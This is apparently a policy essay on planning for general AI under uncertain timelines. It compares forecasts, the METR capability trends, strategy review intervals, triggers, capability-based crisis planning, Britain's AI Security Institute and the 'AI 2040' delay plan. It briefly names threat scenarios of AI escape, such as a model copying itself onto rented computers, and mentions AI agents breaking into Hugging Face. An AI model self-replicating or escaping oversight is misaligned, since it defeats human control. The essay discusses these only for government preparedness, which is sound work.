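- A permanent "futures assembly" of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens would advise on behalf of future generations. Members would serve for about two years on a salary like a legislator's, and wouldn't have to worry about re-election or donors.
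- Posterity impact statements would oblige lawmakers to publish the long-term effects of a bill and say how they would reduce any harm. A British bill from 2020 would have required public bodies to look at least 25 years ahead.
- An upper house of parliament would represent only future people. Its members' pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later.

The evidence is best for the research institutes, and it comes largely from OTA. In a 1990 survey, 91 per cent of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful, and according to one analysis, its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion. That surely gives OTA too much credit, because falling oil prices had already undermined the synthetic fuels programme. Congress closed OTA five years after the survey, so being useful to staff was not enough to keep it open.

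No government has created a futures assembly of this kind. John and MacAskill point to Ireland's citizens' assembly, whose advice led to a referendum on ending the constitutional ban on abortion. That assembly answered specific questions from parliament, and people already cared a lot about abortion. It is hard to know whether a permanent assembly on distant problems would get the same attention. Impact statements have a longer history in environmental law, where opponents have often used them to delay projects. But the British court cases over climate plans show that a duty to publish calculations can force ministers to admit gaps.

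John and MacAskill call the upper house speculative. They think moderate bodies that only advise are less likely to be abolished, and cite Israel and Hungary, whose commissioners for future generations had stronger powers and lasted five and four years. Finland's parliamentary committee supports this view, since it has little power and has lasted more than 30 years, but OTA also could only advise and it still closed. Another problem with the pension idea is that somebody has to choose a measure that will still mean the same thing decades later.

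### Did mature technology matter more?

Perhaps the successful planners chose technologies that already worked. The best test is to compare projects run by the same institutions, in three pairs. EDF did very well with a proven American reactor and badly with Superphénix. MITI did well when it was catching up with IBM and much less well when it had to guess which technologies would work. China's officials exceeded their target for electric cars but fell far short with aircraft engines and advanced chips. The officials, laws and sources of money hardly differed within each pair, so they can't explain the different results.

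The maturity of the technology therefore explains the table's last column better than any single institutional feature, but it doesn't explain every case. British officials know how to insulate a house, yet emissions from homes have fallen slowly. Dutch engineers had never built anything like the Eastern Scheldt barrier, and it worked. Keeping the solid dam in reserve let the country try something new without depending on it for safety.

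A technology's maturity is also a poor predictor of whether a plan lasts. The Fifth Generation project ran its full course with a technology that barely existed, and Britain may repeal its climate act just as wind and solar power have become cheap. Choosing a mature technology is also a decision that institutions make well or badly, as the French argument over reactor types showed.

### Do autocracies plan better?

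The two longest-running plans in the table, the Dutch and the French, both belong to democracies. Governments without elections can certainly keep a plan formally in place too, and many people think they are better at long-term policy because of how the United States and China have handled climate change. The United States left the Paris climate agreement after two of its last three elections, while China kept building solar and wind farms from one five-year plan to the next.

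*Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) scores governments in more than 100 countries from 1960 to 2019 on how far they served their people's long-term interests. The score combines six indicators. Three cover spending on public goods and equal access to schools and health care, and three cover how carefully a government makes decisions. Democracies scored higher in every decade, by at least 0.85 standard deviations after adjusting for differences between countries.

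Economic growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies. Autocracies have had both the fastest growth and some of the worst collapses, a pattern researchers call the "autocratic gamble". If the fast growers had unusually far-sighted leaders, some autocracies should also stand out on the long-term score, but Millemaci and colleagues found no sign of this. They think autocrats who delivered growth mostly did so because it kept them in power.

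This result may be partly built in, because careful decision-making is close to being a part of democracy. Millemaci and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the three indicators for public goods, schools and health, and democracies still scored higher, though the narrower score no longer helped to predict public investment. They can't rule out that countries with good government tend to become democracies, rather than the reverse. A score for schools and hospitals is also only indirect evidence about whether a state can keep up a technology programme.

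Autocracies also differ in economic performance. The University of Chicago Harris School (2025) reports research showing that those under one man's personal rule perform worse than both democracies and dictatorships with functioning institutions. Knutsen, in *Playing the long game*, notes that people who believe in an autocratic advantage used to cite the Soviet Union under Stalin, then South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, and now cite China. In each period they picked whichever autocracies were growing fastest.

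### The limits of comparing a few famous cases

The same criticism applies to any comparison of well-known plans. Hardly anyone remembers most of the national computing programmes that followed Japan's in the 1980s. If many forgotten plans also had protected funds and independent watchdogs, there would be much less reason to think those features keep plans alive and useful. Millemaci and colleagues make this point about autocracies, where case studies "can be marshalled at will to support either side of the argument".

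Small numbers make coincidences likely. The AI strategies are too young to judge and the foresight bodies only advise, which leaves five plans to set against nine features. Suppose that none of the features matters, and that each plan has each feature with a probability of one half. The chance that a given feature matches success and failure perfectly in all five cases is 1 in 32, so the chance that at least one of the nine does so is

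1 − (31/32)⁹ ≈ 25 per cent.

The cases aren't independent either, since Strategic Computing was partly a response to the Japanese project. Jacobs had even fewer cases, so he checked the steps between cause and outcome. His theory would have failed if employers had asked for investment first, but the record shows that they asked for it last. This kind of evidence, and comparisons between pairs of projects run by the same institution, deserve more weight than a pattern across the table.

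The last column is also the least objective, because people often decide what counts as success after they know the result. Someone who judged the French reactors in 1990 by their surplus electricity rather than their low carbon emissions would have rated the same institutions lower. Judging every plan by the aims its founders wrote down would avoid this problem, but it would penalize planners who had good reasons to change their aims.

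## Planning when the arrival date of general AI is unknown

Dutch planners can predict when the sea will have risen by 0.8 metres only to within a range of about 70 years, but they can track the rise with tide gauges. Forecasts made in 2026 for the arrival of general AI are spread just as widely, from 2027 to the second half of the century, and forecasters have no measure of progress that they all accept. Most of the planning methods that researchers propose to governments therefore don't rely on a date, although one proposal is to try to choose the date.

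### The forecasts of 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small American research group known for a 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, expects the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They mean AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than keep the world's best and work without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

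A standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-term questions, expects much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May. The institute asked about commercially available AI that beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their non-physical tasks. The AI must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

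The "if" is easy to overlook. Multiplying the two answers gives the experts' chance of general AI by 2050 as roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent,

and the chance passes one half only in the late 2050s. The experts also put a quarter of their conditional probability before 2040, which makes the overall chance by then about 20 per cent. A minister who wrote "2050" into a plan would be ignoring a one-in-five chance of general AI more than ten years earlier.

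Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, endorse no date of their own but compare the methods other people use. The table adds some of the forecasts they collected:

| Source | When people answered | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms most professionals in all non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
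| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | Early 2026 | AI that passes the site's own tests, an easier standard than most | About 2033 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| The same survey | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

### Why the forecasts differ

Much of the gap arises because the forecasts are about different things. A superhuman AI researcher only has to do one kind of work inside one company, which may keep it secret, while the panel's version of general AI has to be on sale, affordable and good at the work of accountants, architects and other office workers. Both forecasts could therefore be right. The definition also affects policy advice. Sarma and colleagues describe war games in 2024 in which participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined general AI and how much warning they expected.

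The panel also answered about six months before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the study and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Staff who used Anthropic's best unreleased model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive.

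Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They call METR's study the biggest reason for their new forecast, which therefore relies heavily on evidence from one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated in several ways, and most of their results fall between early 2027 and mid-2028. But the methods use much of the same data, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent methods would be.

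Forecasters also disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development. If AI speeds up AI research, better AI arrives sooner and speeds up the research again. When Lifland and colleagues included this loop and fitted their model to METR's estimate, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. When they extended the recent trend in a straight line, the median was later in 2027. Sarma and colleagues mention that AI companies may instead need more and more automation just to keep up their present pace. Better data would help to settle this, but Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

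### How far the forecasts have moved

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive have moved much closer. Sarma and colleagues record that the median forecast on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to 2033 in early 2026. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers brought forward their forecast for machines that outperform people at every task by 13 years, and their forecast for the full automation of labour by 48 years.

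The movement has been much less steady from month to month. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75 per cent. By April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had brought forward Kokotajlo's median for fully capable AI programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

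The August forecasts changed little, but less than three months later the forecasts jumped to 2027. Even the most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance to the acceleration that the forecasters inferred from METR's study in November. A ministry that rewrote its strategy after each revision would have changed direction twice in about a year.

The forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel looked too low even sooner. Its members predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, and their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos.

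Sarma and colleagues consider the general shift towards earlier predicted dates a robust signal and any specific date a weak one. Events since they wrote support both views. An older analysis they cite compared 95 predictions about AI and could not distinguish experts' dates from non-experts'.

### A doubling every 3.6 months

Capabilities themselves are easier to follow than forecasts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the length of task AI can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with answers that can be checked. If the trend held for *m* months, the length would grow by a factor of

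2^(m / 3.6).

The table compares this with a doubling time of seven months, which Sarma and colleagues cite for the period since 2019:

| Period | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1 year | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 4-year term of office | 10,000-fold | 116-fold |
| 5-year plan | 100,000-fold | 380-fold |

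The trend can't be reliably extrapolated to the bottom of the table. Starting from 27 hours, four years of growth at the faster rate would give tasks of about 280,000 hours, or 140 years of full-time work. METR could not time a skilled person on a task that long. Small errors in the doubling time also compound. The results from the two doubling times differ threefold after one year and about 270-fold after five.

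The trend also mostly describes tasks that a computer can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model on millions of problems if a computer can mark the answers, but they can't easily do this for choosing a good research direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* points out that testers also prefer tasks that a computer can mark. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubt whether any finite task length would show that AI can replace a company's programmers.

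The figures are still useful for deciding how often to review a strategy. If officials want to look again before the length of task has tripled, the longest interval they can allow is

doubling time × log₂ 3.

That gives 5.7 months at the current rate, 11 months at the older rate, and 19 months even if the doubling time rises to a year. Officials therefore don't need to know the exact trend to see that four or five years between reviews is too long. Reviews every six months would suit the current pace, and yearly reviews would suit a much slower pace.

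Most legislatures can't rewrite laws that often. The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* quotes Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen comparing the US Senate to a glacier beside a rushing stream, and objects that such talk makes regulation seem hopeless before anyone has tried it. But officials can review the evidence twice a year without asking parliament to change the goals each time. Similarly, the Dutch measure the sea continuously and reconsider their main decisions every six years.

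### Triggers and measures that suit any date

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments start with measures that are worth having whether general AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, or comes from a completely different technology. Their examples are technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress and forums for international cooperation. Other measures make sense only under certain assumptions, such as an early date for strict near-term safety rules or a later one for waiting to see what happens to jobs. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state such assumptions openly.

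Sarma and colleagues want security agencies to test models before release, because these agencies have to respond as soon as a dangerous capability exists. Labour ministries can wait for economic effects before they act, but they have to start building retraining programmes and unemployment insurance funds earlier, because this takes years. Governments should keep supporting research and infrastructure whatever the forecasts are, because stopping and restarting is expensive.

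A common argument for preparing early is that a government loses more by being unprepared than by preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues accept much of this argument but warn that it can justify almost any amount of spending. Premature rules can also favour large companies over small ones and discourage useful research, and the inventions lost as a result can't be counted. These risks are a good reason to begin with testing and staff, which cost little and restrict nobody.

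Researchers disagree about how automatic a trigger should be. Xavier wants tighter controls, and even suspensions, to take effect automatically when certain capabilities or incidents appear. Sarma and colleagues are wary of such "trip wires". AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, yet policy hardly changed. Experts struggle to define a threshold in advance and argue about its importance once a model crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances.

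A trigger that obliges a named official to reassess the plan and publish an answer within a month would avoid most of these problems. It would leave room for judgement but make it harder to do nothing. Sarma and colleagues suggest one such threshold, when AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. According to etnet's *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」*, a summary of an annual industry report, Claude already leads about 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development tasks under human supervision. The two measures may not match, and the figure comes from Anthropic, which could define a "task" differently next year. Sarma and colleagues therefore want AI companies to agree on standard measures now, even if they keep the results private at first.

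Another of their triggers, AI completing software projects of several weeks, could be met soon. The METR trend would rise from 27 hours to 80 hours, or two working weeks, in under six months. The 80-hour figure would apply only to tasks with checkable answers and at a 50 per cent success rate, so officials would also have to decide in advance what counts as completing a project.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi calls a plan bad if it either needs more time than a 2027 arrival of superintelligence would allow or has no fallback if superintelligence takes longer. He says no plan he has seen fully passes this test, because none would make superintelligence likely to go well if companies built it in 2027. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the measures they propose would come too late on the shortest timelines.

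### Capability-based planning

Defence ministries and emergency services often prepare for crises without deciding which one is most likely. They use capability-based planning, which starts from what a government would have to be able to do. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI. One of its examples is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers. Without knowing how likely this is, officials can still ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would allow it to have the computers shut down.

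British practice shows the limits of planning around ranked risks. The government ranks risks by likelihood and impact, and its security assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. An influenza pandemic topped the risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, as they did with Covid-19.

The method has four steps:

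1. Collect varied scenarios. The researchers use four classes of threat: biological, cyber, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. Three yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone intended the harm, divide each class into eight types.
2. List capabilities as pairs of an action and a target, such as containing a model or containing its computing power.
3. Judge each capability in each scenario. Does it apply, could the government use it in time, and is it indispensable? Then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
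4. Choose a decision rule and count. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability passes in a scenario if it applies, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores no more than 2 for side effects.

For example, if a power to shut down data centres passed in 8 of 32 scenarios, its score would be 0.25. A government that cares mainly about the worst cases can apply a different rule to the same judgements.

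Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of their 65 capabilities, each no more than twice, so their results are mainly illustrative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. But when they counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios and containing a model's deployment in 32 per cent. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so the response would fail if even one were missing. Existing agencies seemed better prepared for biological and cyber threats than for loss of control.

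The result depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. Of 15 scenarios that American emergency planners once used, 12 were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards it. The AI scenarios fit a future of very rapid progress better than a slow one. A government would also learn little from a matrix showing that coordination is useful. It could learn more from the third step, which would reveal missing legal powers and agencies that each expect another to take charge.

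### Britain's ten-year strategy and its institute

Triggers and crisis plans work only if officials can tell what a model can do. Britain published a ten-year National AI Strategy in September 2021. It promised long-term investment, wider use of AI across the economy and sensible regulation. It also recognised the long-term risk of general AI whose goals don't match people's, which few governments mentioned at the time. But the strategy didn't create an organisation that could test models for such risks, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 14 months later.

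In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government gave £100 million to a taskforce on the most advanced AI models, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute recruited researchers from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind and began testing models, some of them before release. Labour won the 2024 election, published its own AI action plan in January 2025 and renamed the institute the AI Security Institute a month later. The ten-year strategy stopped being the main guide to policy in less than four years, but the institute survived the change of government.

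The institute was a response to ChatGPT, and nobody had planned it in 2021. But its survival suggests that a new government can keep a skilled team more easily than its predecessor's strategy. The staff can start work on new kinds of model without waiting for a new plan. Sarma and colleagues want other countries to develop similar arrangements for secure testing before release.

The government gave the institute no legal power to demand models, so it has relied on companies to provide them. According to etnet, the White House now requires leading American developers to pass a US security review before they give new models to the British institute. Britain can employ the institute's experts for decades, but the US government may decide which models they can examine.

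### AI 2040, a plan to delay superintelligence

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project proposes to create more time through "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. In this scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040. Companies would have fully automated AI research in 2030 without the agreement.

In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend a plan in which all AI research becomes public, so that governments can see what companies are doing and enforce limits. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, which makes it harder for any one of them to gain decisive power. Countries also deliberately accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a form of deterrence in which each side could destroy the other's AI computers. Supporting papers discuss how to verify the agreement, how to find secret projects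 and how the agreement could break down. Kokotajlo and colleagues stress that they are recommending this future, not predicting it, though they think it plausible enough to aim for.

The plan is presented as a detailed story because many policy proposals sound good until someone tries to describe how they would succeed. The detail makes the plan's political assumptions easier to see. In a comment on the announcement, Csaba Tóth, a reader, doubts that politicians will come to see AI and competition with China as one problem by 2028. He also asks why a government that believed in the danger would leave superintelligence in private hands when it could take over the companies. The plan needs governments strong enough to make companies publish their research, so it should explain why those governments wouldn't also take over the companies.

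Companies would resist publication. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's study because it might help competitors, and under Plan A the company would routinely have to publish that kind of evidence.

The plan's dates are also a problem. In November the same group forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027, two years before the agreement in its scenario. If that forecast is right, governments can't follow the scenario's timetable, though an early agreement would still give them time. Lifland and colleagues now call for an urgent pause or slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

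### Private companies and rival states

Even a well-prepared government controls little of the technology. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total, up to $740 billion, is 23 times the $32 billion a year that the US security commission wanted for public AI research outside defence. The comparison is inexact, because some of the money pays for things other than AI and building data centres isn't research. But a government can't match that spending from an ordinary science budget, and the companies also decide which models to release and what to tell officials about the ones they don't.

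The companies can't easily slow down alone either. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. The White House Accord, which most of these companies signed, covers monitoring and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. A company that slows down also needs to know that its competitors have slowed down too, and there is still no common system for checking this.

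The same difficulty arises between states. If one country delays a model by a year and its rival doesn't, the first may lose its lead without making the world much safer. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account called for AI to remain under human control (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

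The American treasury secretary also said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and regular talks might lead to further agreements. But Plan A depends on a limit on how capable AI may become and a way for each government to check that the other is keeping to it, and neither government has announced either.

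### If institutions set the pace

Some researchers think the discussion pays too much attention to what AI can do in a laboratory. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI a transformative technology, but argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than the models and so set the pace of its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

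Hospitals are a good example, as Singer pointed out when discussing China's AI Plus initiative. If a hospital needs ten years to fit a better diagnostic model into its routines, a health ministry has ten years to plan, even if the model improves tenfold in the first year. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's results on designing tests and judging arguments support their view that this gap is growing.

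METR's study of Anthropic, on the other hand, found no significant bottleneck that would stop capabilities from improving further. Both findings can be true, because METR studied how fast a company improves its models, while Kapoor and colleagues studied how fast everyone else can use them. But the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need any institution to adopt them first, so a government can't rely on slow adoption to give it time to prepare its security.

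Slow institutions are also a mixed blessing for planners, because ministries and parliaments are slow too. Kapoor and colleagues regard existing institutions as a source of stability but want serious reforms, and they call resilience, the ability of society to withstand harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Much of the work of building resilience, such as securing hospital computers or retraining teachers, takes years and would be useful under any of the forecasts. Governments should already have started it if Lifland and colleagues are right about the pace of change, though they still have time to finish it if Kapoor and colleagues are right.
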